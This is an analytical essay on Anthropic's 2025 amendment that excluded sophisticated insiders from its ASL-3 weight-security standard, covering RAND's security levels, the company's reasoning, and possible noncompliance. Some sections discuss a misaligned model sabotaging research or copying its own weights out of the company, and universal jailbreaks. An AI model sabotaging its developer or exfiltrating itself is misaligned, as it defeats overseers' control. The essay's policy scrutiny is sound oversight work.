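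The change affects, for example, an engineer with a legitimate reason to request access. She has her key, her justification is true, and her colleague approves it, so two-party control works as designed and she gets access. Whether she can then copy the weights depends on the limits on outgoing data and on how quickly someone would notice. Anthropic called those limits "preliminary" and wrote that it expected them *over time* to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Version 2.1 would have required the Safeguards Report to explain why the company was still highly protected against her, but version 2.2 does not require the report to consider her at all.

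Anthropic reported that it was still reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Every organization has some, often for good reasons, such as a repair that cannot wait for a second person. An exception that lets an employee with access act alone would have counted against the company under the old footnote, but under the new one it counts only if it also helps an attacker who remains in scope. Anthropic can also replace or relax most of the controls without amending the policy, because the policy names broad areas of work and few specific measures. Anthropic remains committed to strengthening its protections against insiders, but the commitment has no date or test.

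Suppose the invented firm adopts two-party control, abolishing persistent access and making all 30 of its most privileged employees request permission each time. This improves its security, but on the broader reading of "sophisticated", the number of employees outside the standard stays at 300, because all of them can still request access. On the narrower reading, the number drops to however many hold a permission at that moment. So if a company reads its own definitions broadly, one of the best measures it can take against insiders does not reduce the number of employees outside the standard.

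### Where RAND puts insiders

Under the policy, Anthropic is to align "where appropriate" with guidance such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels and the kind of attacker a system at each level should be able to stop. These levels are separate from Anthropic's ASLs, despite the similar numbering.

RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) aims to stop most professional but opportunistic attacks. It does not cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. A system at SL3 can probably stop "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", a group in which RAND includes disgruntled employees, well-resourced terrorist organizations and industrial spies. Protection against the leading state-sponsored groups starts at SL4.

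Apart from insiders, RAND's list of SL3 attackers is close to Anthropic's own list for ASL-3. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy also covered employees, with a narrow exception for state agents. Since version 2.2, Anthropic has aimed for roughly SL3 against outsiders but has required no more protection against employees with access than RAND does at SL2. RAND grouped insiders with these outsiders because robust defense against either takes comparable investment, though not all the same measures. Anthropic departed from the guidance it cites by leaving insiders out at this level. The amendment could still be right, since a company may have reasons to treat one group as less dangerous.

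RAND's measures for SL3 show what a promise against such employees would involve, and how far the reported controls went toward it.

| RAND's measure at SL3 | What Anthropic had reported by May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nobody has persistent access to the weights | Permission to access the weights expires automatically |
| At least two people approve changes to sensitive code, and several approve any full copy of the weights | A second person approves access to the weights; some code changes need additional reviews |
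| Even authorized users work through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy | Preliminary limits on outgoing data |
| At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them | No figures |
| A program against insider threats, with extensive screening every six months of employees who have access | A structured insider threat program, among the plans of October 2024 |

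Anthropic had thus built part of what RAND recommends, but the footnote is hard to reconcile with the table's top row. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who may have "persistent access" to systems that process weights. RAND would not permit such a group at SL3, at least if those systems expose the weights themselves. The invented firm would fall short too, because it has 30 people with standing access and RAND allows none. It would also have to move most of the other 270 to interfaces that do not expose the weights.

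RAND's recommendations suggest that a company can protect its model weights even from employees whose jobs require access to them. In one design, researchers run whatever code they like on a protected server, but each can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, a single researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a one-terabyte model. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the time to about 21 years. Fifty researchers who conspired and used their whole quotas could copy the smaller file in five months, so RAND also recommends a cap on the number of accounts, a generous safety margin in the limits, and monitoring. The design makes research less convenient, but it does not require the company to trust each person who uses the weights.

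Perhaps few developers have reached this point. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their levels.

RAND offers its levels as a rough benchmark and explicitly not as a compliance standard, and the experts it interviewed disagreed about some of the details. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company sharply cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. But the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it.

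## Testing Anthropic's reason for excluding insiders

Anthropic explained the May amendment in two sentences of the version 2.2 changelog. It wrote that the dangers that trigger the ASL-3 Security Standard "do not warrant protection" against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It argued this separately for the two thresholds that require the standard, CBRN-3 for weapons and AI R&D-4 for automated research.

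Its argument about CBRN-3 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards.
2. A universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely to bring this about than theft of the weights.
3. Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights.
4. These employees therefore do not significantly affect the level of risk, and the standard need not cover them.

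Its argument about AI R&D-4 is shorter:

5. The danger comes from AI systems that sabotage the company from inside, acting on their own.
6. This danger generally does not depend on theft of the weights.
7. The standard therefore need not cover insiders who might steal them.

Anthropic needs both arguments, because the footnote applies the same exclusion at both thresholds. If only the argument about weapons succeeds, the exclusion was justified for Claude Opus 4, which received ASL-3 security because of CBRN-3, but would not be justified for a later model that can do a researcher's job.

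### Why theft may matter less than jailbreaks

The premise about large numbers is consistent with the rest of the policy. In the table of thresholds, Anthropic writes that a CBRN-3 model "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this kind of damage. Very few people want to cause it, and most of those who tried would fail even with help. In its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic, drawing on consultations with biosecurity experts, wrote that the work takes considerable knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often stalls at one or more difficult steps. If only one user in several million is both willing and able, an unguarded model is far more dangerous with millions of users than with a few dozen.

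Anthropic is probably also right that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft. Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, but a thief has to reach systems that the company guards. Before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for defeating its new safeguards. This program and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company says it found remedies. By comparison, RAND counted only one irreversible leak of a leading model, or arguably two, in the years up to 2024.

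### What follows a jailbreak or a theft

Anthropic compared only the likelihood of the two events, but risk also depends on what happens afterwards. In the ASL-3 report of 22 May 2025, eight days after the amendment took effect, the company recognized that stolen weights would give lasting, unmonitored access, and it treated that access as central to the weapons danger. Theft therefore leads directly to unguarded use, which Anthropic named in the changelog as the danger.

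The report and the changelog are consistent, since the less likely of two events can have the worse consequences. But comparing them shows large differences that the changelog leaves out.

| | Universal jailbreak | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic see the misuse? | Often, through its monitoring | No |
| Can Anthropic stop it? | It aims to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of discovery | No |
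| How well does the model work? | Some jailbreaks make it much less capable | At full ability, and the holder can train it further |
| Who can use it? | Anyone with an account who learns the technique | Whoever has a copy and the computing power to run it |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jailbreak is ten times as likely as a theft in a given year, that Anthropic closes each jailbreak after four weeks, and that a stolen copy stays useful for two years. For every theft, there would be ten jailbreaks giving a total of 40 weeks of unguarded use, while the theft would give 104. But if each jailbreak reached three times as many people as the stolen copy, the 40 weeks would count as 120, and jailbreaks would be the larger source of unguarded use. Anthropic's conclusion could be correct, but it doesn't follow from the claim that jailbreaks are more likely.

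Anthropic built its new filters to make effective jailbreaks substantially harder to find. The better they work, the more of the remaining risk comes from theft.

Anthropic was itself uncertain about some of the quantities in its argument. In the ASL-3 report, it said it would keep assessing how long a person must use a model before it helps them significantly, and how many potential attackers there are. If a few hours of use were enough, a short-lived jailbreak would be nearly as bad as a theft. But Anthropic states in the report that most of the danger comes from help over long periods and many exchanges. That makes lasting access more valuable to an attacker and weakens the case for treating theft as secondary.

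### One thief can supply many users

If fewer employees have access to the model's weights, a theft is less likely. But that does not limit how many people end up with the model after a theft, because anyone who has the weights can copy them for others.

Greenblatt raised this objection in the same post in which he questioned whether the amendment was minor. He argued that as models become more valuable, people will have reasons other than weapons to steal them, and a model stolen for those reasons could still spread widely. The danger would then grow as people learned to get more out of the same weights. Anthropic makes a similar allowance elsewhere in the policy, where testers judging whether a model is safely below a threshold must allow for someone stealing it in the following months and improving it enough to cross that threshold.

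In Greenblatt's scenario, the model reaches large numbers of people only if it leaks a second time after the original theft. If an engineer sold the weights to a company that wanted a cheap rival to Claude, the company would have good reason to keep them secret, since publishing them would destroy its advantage and expose the crime. Widespread release is therefore less likely than the original theft, though a company that buys stolen weights may well guard them less carefully than Anthropic did.

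Stolen weights could also go directly to people who want a weapon. The number of users matters because very few ordinary users are dangerous, but a terrorist group that buys a stolen model has already shown its intentions, so that one group may warrant more concern than a million ordinary users.

An Anthropic employee later partly answered this point in a reply to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The employee wrote that the main concern at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and that security that stops most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain them. The reply is plausible as a forecast of who will attempt a theft, because a lone extremist is unlikely to recruit an engineer inside an AI company. But it fits poorly with the changelog's emphasis on large numbers of users. If small groups are the main concern,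 selling stolen weights to just one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. By July 2026, Anthropic was recommending that developers show that neither ordinary use nor theft of weights would significantly help individuals and small teams cause a catastrophe.

A defender of the amendment might add that other companies will soon release equally capable models with weaker protection, so one more unguarded copy changes little. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic had intended its policy to describe safeguards that would keep risk acceptable if every developer adopted similar ones. Anthropic did not cite competitors in the changelog.

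### How the number of people changes the risk

Anthropic's conclusion that a "relatively small number" of employees makes no significant difference depends on what that number is. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and people act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people steals them that year is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher or lower. The groups below come from the hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees used earlier.

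| People with access | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance of a theft in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (standing access only) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 300 (also counting those who can request access) | 3% | 14% |
| 600 (also counting everyone on a broad reading of "systems that process model weights") | 6% | 26% |

Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable with 30 people, but with 300 the firm would lose a model about once every 34 years. A company that trains several dangerous models a decade could not easily dismiss that risk. The changelog's claim could therefore be true or false depending on the number of people, which Anthropic has not published.

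The chance per person matters as much as the number of people. If careful screening reduced that chance to 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk from 300 people would fall back to 0.3%. The chance could also rise for everyone at once, for example if a buyer would pay far more, so a rate that held for last year's model may be too low for the next.

Whether a 3% risk is significant depends on the harm. One of the few public figures is Greenblatt's guess that current models would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if nobody put any safeguards on them. Suppose that a stolen model would cause the same number if it became available to everyone, which is probably an overestimate, and that one theft in ten would make it that widely available. Then 300 people with access would add about 150 expected deaths a year, and 30 people about 15. These inputs are too uncertain to settle the matter, but they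 show that even a small probability of theft can mean a level of harm that would count as serious under most safety policies. Anthropic would need an estimate of this kind to support the word "significantly".

Greenblatt also objects that criminal groups often work through an employee's account. To use invented numbers, suppose such criminals would have a 3% yearly chance of reaching the weights without two-party approval, and that colleagues reject 19 of every 20 requests that lack a real purpose. Two-party approval would then reduce the chance to 0.15%. It therefore protects well against hacked accounts, but much less against a disloyal engineer whose requests all have a real purpose.

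A harder case is an employee who acts under threat. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic includes coercion of employees among the attacks it considered. If a criminal gang forces an engineer with access to help it, the attack involves both an organized crime group, which the standard covers, and a sophisticated insider, which it does not. Anthropic did not explain whether the standard covers such an attack.

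### The case for a lower bar on weapons

Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security is not very important at the CBRN-3 threshold, and he thought Anthropic's lower bar was defensible there. He also did not think a temporary period of weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a great danger in itself, partly because he thought the threshold should already include some caution, so that a model triggers the ASL-3 standard before it is clearly dangerous.

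Strict protection against people who already have access can slow research a great deal, which strengthens the case for a lower bar. The discussion under Greenblatt's post included two examples of such protection. A company might require a randomly chosen colleague to inspect all the code and commands that a researcher wants to run on the weights, or it might cut its offices and data centers off from the internet. If the benefit at CBRN-3 is small, a company could reasonably decide to spend the effort elsewhere.

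The Anthropic employee who described the terrorist threat also argued that guarding against people with authorized access has limited extra benefit, because the company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and to vet it. Anthropic does have those reasons, since it would lose a great deal if a model were stolen. But if a stolen model helped someone make a weapon, most of the damage would fall on other people. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore spend too little on preventing it, and a safety policy exists largely to make up the difference.

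Anthropic did not mention cost in the changelog, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection it gave up or what it saved. It also did not say what it had learned since October 2024, when CBRN-3 had the same definition and the standard covered most insider risk. The plans Anthropic posted that month listed reducing insider risk as one purpose of dividing up access to sensitive assets. Its work with biosecurity experts may have changed its view of theft since then, in which case the changelog would have been the natural place to explain how.

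### A different reason for excluding states

In the policy's main text, Anthropic gives a different reason for excluding states that target it, which is that the model would not meaningfully help them do harm. That reason concerns what the thief would gain, while the changelog's concerns how much the thief adds to the total risk.

Anthropic can test what a thief would gain from the model by giving it to experts and measuring how much it helps them. If it helps them a lot, the company can restore the excluded attackers to the list. But no test of the model can show whether employees with access are too few to matter. Anthropic would need figures on access, screening and past incidents to judge that, and the policy does not commit it to collecting or reviewing them for this purpose.

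The reason given in the main text supports part of the amendment. If a government would gain nothing from the weights, it makes little difference whether it gets them by hacking or through an employee it has compromised, so Anthropic could have excluded state-compromised insiders for that reason alone. But the reason does not apply to an engineer who steals the weights to sell them, because the buyer may have no weapons expertise and much to gain.

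The argument that a thief would have nothing to gain also fails for research models. A state that already has expert weapons scientists may learn little from a CBRN-3 model, but nearly every developer, public or private, could use an automated AI researcher. Anthropic therefore cannot easily rely on that argument at AI R&D-4 and has to justify excluding insiders with the argument about sabotage.

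### Why protect a research model from theft at all?

AI R&D-4 requires only one ASL-3 standard, the one against theft of the model's weights. If the danger at this threshold is generally unrelated to theft, Anthropic chose a safeguard against a different danger.

Anthropic's earlier explanation of the threshold fits the security requirement better. When Anthropic added AI research abilities to the policy in October 2024, it wrote in the changelog that they could bring "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI", possibly too fast for it to evaluate and address the new risks. That danger depends heavily on who has the model. If a careless developer stole it, progress could speed up where Anthropic could not control the results. By May 2025, Anthropic was describing the danger at AI R&D-4 as sabotage by the model itself. This description fits the requirement, added in March, to make a case about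 misaligned goals, but it leaves the security requirement without an obvious purpose.

The two can be reconciled in several ways. Anthropic wrote that the dangers "generally" do not depend on theft, which allows for exceptions. It may also have wanted ASL-3 security early, as a step toward the stronger protection that AI R&D-5 requires. Or it may value weight security because it helps stop a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company. These are sensible reasons to keep the security requirement, but they don't justify excluding employees with access from the threats it covers while keeping everyone else.

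The argument that theft hardly matters at AI R&D-4 would apply equally to corporate espionage teams and to Anthropic's own engineers, yet Anthropic kept corporate espionage on the list of covered attackers. A rival company is among the most likely buyers of an automated researcher, and a disloyal engineer is one of the people best placed to supply it.

### What a stolen research model could do

Greenblatt argued for protection at this threshold. He reasoned that an AI system able to replace an entry-level researcher would also be faster and cheaper, and better than people at some narrow tasks. He therefore expected models past this point to speed up AI research considerably, and thought it would be dangerous for hostile or less careful developers to obtain one. He guessed that a model just over the threshold would make research about 1.5 times as fast, and thought the forecasting scenario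 *AI 2027* implied a figure closer to two.

At 1.5 times the usual speed, a developer gets 18 months of progress in a year. Whether that leads to a catastrophe depends on what the developer does with the progress, so the harm is less direct than with a weapon. But a company that hopes to use a technical lead to spend more time on safety would lose some of that lead as soon as a competitor got its model.

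A defender of the amendment could reply that the most worrying hostile developers are states, and that the ASL-3 standard never covered states that target Anthropic directly. If a government can already break in, defending against its agents on Anthropic's staff adds little. This reply works for governments, but it does not cover private companies. Most of them cannot attack as a state can, but they could perhaps pay an employee.

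Greenblatt considered the upper end of the range more important, since ASL-3 security has to suffice for every model short of AI R&D-5. Anthropic's own figures give an idea of how long that stretch is. AI R&D-5 corresponds to a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in one year. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms and improvements after training have to supply the rest:

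1,000 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 240-fold

At their usual pace, these improvements multiply effective compute by 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 each year. A 240-fold gain normally takes about 2.6 years (8.4^2.6 ≈ 250), so research would have to move about 2.6 times as fast as usual to trigger AI R&D-5 without extra chips. Greenblatt put the trigger higher, at something like a fivefold acceleration, and warned that the company might notice late because of measurement delays.

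On either figure, the exclusion would apply to models that speed up research far more than would the junior researcher used to define the lower threshold. An engineer could steal a model that more than doubles the pace of research for whoever received it, and Anthropic could still meet its security standard. Greenblatt concluded that AI R&D-4 itself should probably trigger ASL-4 security, which is close to what Anthropic had led readers to expect before March 2025.

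### When the model is the insider

Later evidence gives some support to Anthropic's argument about sabotage. The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic finalized the report in October 2025 as a trial of the kind of case it expected to need for a model that crosses the threshold for automating research. The report considers nine ways such harm could begin, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and attempts to influence government decisions. Eight of the nine do not require anyone to remove the weights from the company.

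The count is less informative than it looks, because Anthropic limited the report to harm caused largely by the model's own actions and left out dangers in which people who intend harm play a central role. Such a report will include few thefts by people, however serious. It confirms that sabotage is a real danger separate from theft, but it cannot show that theft is unimportant at the same threshold.

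The ninth possibility is that the model copies its own weights to an outside server and keeps running there. Anthropic considered the stakes lower than for most of the others and thought it would very probably detect an attempt. It was moderately reassured by the security of the weights, including two-party control and strict limits on outgoing data. These measures offered "fairly strong assurances" against AI agents less able than human experts. Anthropic judged it unlikely, "though not impossible", that an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could get its weights out without being stopped.

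An AI agent that works with an engineer's permissions is in much the same position as the engineer, with legitimate reasons to use the company's systems and whatever access the engineer has given it. Controls that restrain a disloyal employee would often restrain a misaligned model too. So even if internal sabotage by AI is the main danger at AI R&D-4, that danger is a reason for Anthropic to build defenses against insiders with access. Anthropic's reassurance about Claude Opus 4 rested in large part on the model's unreliability on long tasks, and a model that can fully replace a researcher would be a more capable adversary.

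Anthropic can answer that the policy addresses this danger elsewhere, in the required case about misaligned goals, which could include the security of the weights. The safeguard against the model would then survive the May amendment, and only the protection against people would be weaker. The claim that the real danger is sabotage does not justify that remaining gap. By July 2026 Anthropic treated misaligned AI and automated research as separate dangers, and for automated research it recommended safeguards against even malicious insiders with the highest access.

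## Checking the timing: eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic could have made its argument for excluding insiders on 31 March 2025, when it issued version 2.1 and left the insider footnote unchanged, because the argument did not rest on anything the company reported learning that spring. It waited until 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive ASL-3 protection. The date matters because the old wording may already have applied to the model before its release. If it did, and Anthropic's security fell short of it, the company was breaking its own policy until the amendment lowered the requirement.

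### The known and missing dates

In its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the model in February 2025, Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 was still enough but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. It had tested six versions of the model from different stages of training. In trials using stand-in tasks for weapons work, some participants had done better with the model's help. Anthropic also reported "significant progress towards ASL-3 readiness".

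After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model to the ASL-3 standard whether or not tests had shown a need. In its report on activating ASL-3, it explained that it wanted to have the protections ready before the policy required them and to start refining them early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 |
| After that launch, exact date not public | Anthropic decides to prepare ASL-3 protections early |
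| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 takes effect, with the old insider footnote |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 takes effect, with the narrower footnote |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and activates ASL-3 |
| 23 May 2025 | Greenblatt publishes his criticism |
| Not public | Anthropic concludes that it cannot rule out a need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| Not public | Anthropic's officers approve its ASL-3 security as sufficient |

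The two missing dates at the bottom matter most because the policy requires the company to strengthen security in response to its conclusion about a model, which it may reach well before release.

### What the policy required before the security was ready

Version 2.1 was in force until 14 May. Anthropic kept its rules for this situation unchanged in version 2.2, so the amendment affected only how much security those rules required.

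Once a model becomes notably more capable than the last fully tested model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer should "ideally" decide within about a month whether it is safely below each threshold. The rules also cover models that Anthropic only stores, so the duty to protect Claude Opus 4 could have begun before the model's release.

If the officers cannot clear a model and the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, Anthropic must "promptly" reduce the risk by taking equivalent interim measures or, failing those, by deleting the weights. The two officers approve the interim measures and must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place, Anthropic also may not train another model with at least as much effective compute as the one that needs protection.

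Interim measures must provide the same assurance as the full standard, so they must protect against the same attackers. Under the policy in force before 14 May, an isolated network holding Claude Opus 4 would have needed to guard against most insider risk, including risk from the engineers who ran it.

Interim measures also leave the limit on training in force, so they would have let Anthropic keep Claude Opus 4 but not train a larger successor. Only meeting the full security standard lifts that limit, and it does so even if the safeguards against misuse are unfinished. Anthropic therefore had a strong commercial reason to declare its security sufficient, apart from any wish to release Claude Opus 4 on time.

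The policy does not define "promptly" as a specific number of days, so a short gap between the officers' conclusion and the first protective step would not clearly have violated it.

### Was the activation a precaution?

In its 22 May announcement, Anthropic said it had "proactively decided" to launch Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and noted that its policy allows it to use a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs one. If the choice was entirely voluntary, Anthropic was not required to have ASL-3 security before that day and could not have violated the policy's old wording.

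That description fits the decision to prepare early better than the decision to apply the standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but could not do so for Claude Opus 4. Once the company reached that conclusion, its policy required the safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, later described the decision in the same terms. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay giving his personal views, he wrote that the company turned on the protections once its argument for low risk no longer seemed strong enough. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The activation was a precaution in that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. But the policy requires that kind of precaution, so calling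 the activation a precaution does not mean the duty began on 22 May.

The duty might have started before the officers reached any conclusion. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it must apply a higher standard if it has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. The policy also allows Anthropic to store a model only if it is far enough below the thresholds or has the required safeguards. Read literally, these passages would have required ASL-3 security for Claude Opus 4 from the moment it existed until tests cleared it.

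The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the month the policy allows for testing, since Anthropic would have to meet the higher standard for every promising model before finding out whether the model required it. Under the more natural reading, the duty starts when the officers decide they cannot clear the model. But this lets the people bound by the duty influence when it begins.

### Greenblatt's inference

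Greenblatt suspected that when Anthropic found it could not clear Claude Opus 4, its security met the new wording but not the old. He asked why Anthropic would otherwise have changed the wording. He called the late amendment "quite suggestive" of noncompliance before 14 May, but did not claim to have proved it.

The amendment's timing, shortly before launch, could have explanations other than a failure to meet the old standard. Staff preparing the Safeguards Report may have been the first to test the footnote's wording against real controls, and they may have found it unworkable. Anthropic may also have met the old standard but found it too burdensome to maintain.

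Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how much weight the inference can bear. Take an initial 25% chance that Anthropic's security fell short of the old wording. If a company in that position would amend the policy 60% of the time, and a company that met the standard would do so 15% of the time, then the amendment raises the chance of a shortfall to 57%:

(0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.15) ≈ 0.57

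These inputs are guesses, and a reader who thinks companies often tidy up policies before a launch has reason to use a figure higher than 15%. More importantly, a shortfall would be a breach only if Anthropic had also reached its conclusion about the model before 14 May and lacked adequate interim measures. With even odds on each condition, the chance of a breach would be about 14%. The amendment can therefore be good evidence that security fell short even if a breach is unlikely.

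Greenblatt himself listed several ways in which Anthropic could have stayed within its policy. Internal records could decide between them and a breach.

| Possibility | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular security met the old standard throughout | The security Safeguards Report, or a draft of it, and audit findings from before 14 May |
| Temporary measures met the old standard | The interim plan shared with the board and the Trust, and logs of who could reach the weights |
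| Anthropic reached its conclusion about the model only on or after 14 May | The Capability Report, which sets out the test results, and the officers' dated decision |
| Anthropic broke the policy and did not disclose it | Internal reports of noncompliance and the officer's notices to the board |

### Regular security that met the old standard

Anthropic had been planning ASL-3 security since at least October 2024, and by 22 May it had built the access controls and other protections described earlier. Outside auditors had reviewed its initial design. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the range the policy expects. Given all this, Anthropic could reasonably have judged that it had mitigated "most insider risk".

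The same report also contains evidence against this possibility. The auditors made "important suggestions" for improving the design, and Anthropic did not say when the audits took place or which suggestions it had carried out by 14 May. Anthropic states explicitly in the report that it believed it met the ASL-3 standard for misuse, but it makes no such statement about security and instead describes work still to do. The omission may mean little, because Anthropic clearly implied that its security was sufficient by activating the standard. But Anthropic also published a separate account of its safeguards against misuse, and its ASL-3 report does not link to an equivalent for security.

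Karnofsky's essay contains the most direct evidence. He recalled that people were confused about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought the goal was to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Others thought Anthropic was not trying to withstand sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believed the company probably met this lower bar, even without its limits on outgoing data.

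The version 2.1 footnote fell between these two goals. Its narrow exclusion favored the first group, but it promised protection against only "most" insider risk. If "most" meant stopping nearly every employee with access, Karnofsky's account makes it hard to believe the regular security was good enough. But if it meant stopping the majority of staff, including the many who never work with the weights, Anthropic may have complied easily.

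Anthropic's rule for unintended ambiguity could have settled the matter in its favor, because the company could have followed the looser meaning if either officer had adopted it before 14 May. Nobody at Anthropic has publicly said that this happened. The essay is also limited evidence, because Karnofsky wrote it nine months later to defend a much larger loosening of the policy and did not discuss the state of security on any particular date.

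### Temporary protection

Anthropic could have met a demanding standard for a few weeks without being able to sustain it. For example, it could have kept Claude Opus 4 on an isolated network, given only a handful of people direct access, and made every other tester use a restricted interface. Greenblatt suggested it might also have deleted any copies outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.

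This possibility would explain the timing well. A small isolated network may be enough while a company tests a model, but Anthropic then had to run Claude Opus 4 for customers on many servers, some of them belonging to partners. Temporary protection would have become impractical around launch, when Anthropic would have needed a standard that its regular security could meet.

No public document shows that Anthropic relied on interim measures for security. Neither its ASL-3 report nor its announcement mentions them, but the policy requires the officers to share such a plan only with the board and the Trust, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no plan. Relying on interim measures would also have barred Anthropic from training a model of equal or greater effective compute in the meantime, which might have left more visible signs. Anthropic has not reported a pause, though it may have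 had no such model in training.

Greenblatt also considered the possibility that a last-minute assessment found the security inadequate and Anthropic used temporary measures until it changed the policy. He thought the company might have complied in that case, but that relying on such a late assessment would be bad practice.

### A decision after 14 May

If the officers reached their conclusion about Claude Opus 4 on or after 14 May, only the new wording ever applied to the model. Anthropic's public statements are compatible with this. According to its announcement, Anthropic decided on ASL-3 "in the lead up to" the release, and on launch day it was still evaluating whether the model needed the standard.

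But this would have left at most eight days for the remaining steps. Before releasing the model, the officers had to decide that the safeguards were good enough, confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, and share their decisions and the reports behind them with the board and the Trust. A late formal decision is still possible, because Anthropic had already decided to prepare and could have done much of this work in advance.

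Anthropic seems less likely to have still been in real doubt eight days before the release. In February it had thought there was a substantial possibility that its next model would require ASL-3, and it had begun testing models during training. Its outside testers found that Claude Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic probably saw at least some of this evidence before the final week. The policy's one-month period is only a target, so the officers could have waited for more results without clearly breaking a rule.

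Greenblatt called this explanation "technically possible" and hoped it was wrong. He thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had held back its evaluations until a lower standard was in force. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic did this.

The policy requires Anthropic to notify a relevant US government body if a model requires more protection than ASL-2, and the date of any such notice might help establish when the company reached that conclusion. A notice sent before 14 May would show that it did so while the old wording was in force. A later notice, or none at all, would prove less, because Anthropic maintained that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3.

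### An undisclosed breach

The remaining possibility is that Anthropic concluded before 14 May that it could not clear the model, had security that fell short of the old wording, and used no adequate temporary measures. The evidence for this is circumstantial and does not show that all three conditions held at once. It consists of the late amendment, the lack of any explanation for its timing, and Karnofsky's view that stopping sophisticated insiders was unrealistic.

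Anthropic has disclosed its own mistakes before, which is some evidence against a hidden breach. When it issued version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first version, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and omitting some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

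That episode is also a precedent for the pattern Greenblatt suspected, in which Anthropic misses a requirement and then relaxes it. In the update that disclosed the late evaluations, Anthropic doubled the permitted interval from three months to six and publicly explained why. When it relaxed a requirement in May 2025, it did not report having missed one. Either it had nothing to report or it was less open than before.

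Anthropic's internal checks may not have revealed a breach. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of noncompliance and also decides what the policy means. The officer must promptly tell the board about cases that pose material risk, but may leave cases of minimal risk for a quarterly summary. Staff can report anonymously, and a separate procedure lets them take complaints about the officer's conduct to board members. The policy commits Anthropic to releasing information about noncompliance reports "periodically" but sets no deadline.

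An outside review would be more convincing, but the one Anthropic promised might not answer the question. About once a year, the company is to commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, not what outcomes they produced. The reviewer could establish when the officers signed a decision or whether they had shared an interim plan, without judging whether the weights were safe from an engineer. The policy does not promise to publish the findings.

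Anthropic has not said publicly whether it complied with the old insider wording before 14 May 2025. As of November 2026, its policy updates page had no compliance review covering that spring. Karnofsky's essay comes closest to an answer from inside the company, but it does not address the question directly. Press coverage has not answered the question either. Obsolete reported on the promise to define ASL-4, and Anthropic's replies to Lovely dealt with that promise.

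### The case for and against late changes

Greenblatt and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt also disagreed about the timing, apart from whether Anthropic had broken a rule. In a reply to Greenblatt on 26 May, Cotton-Barratt partly defended late changes. He argued that companies often understand a risk better as they get closer to it, so even an unbiased company may conclude late that a lower standard is appropriate. He accepted that outsiders would struggle to tell such a judgment from a biased one, and he took this as a reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies. He valued voluntary policies mainly for what they reveal about a company's current thinking.

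Greenblatt answered that voluntary policies are useful largely because people can criticize them in advance and press for better ones, and that a last-minute change leaves no time for this. He conceded that a reasonable company might sometimes weaken a policy just as it comes into use, but thought others should see this as somewhat bad by default, particularly if the company does not explain it well.

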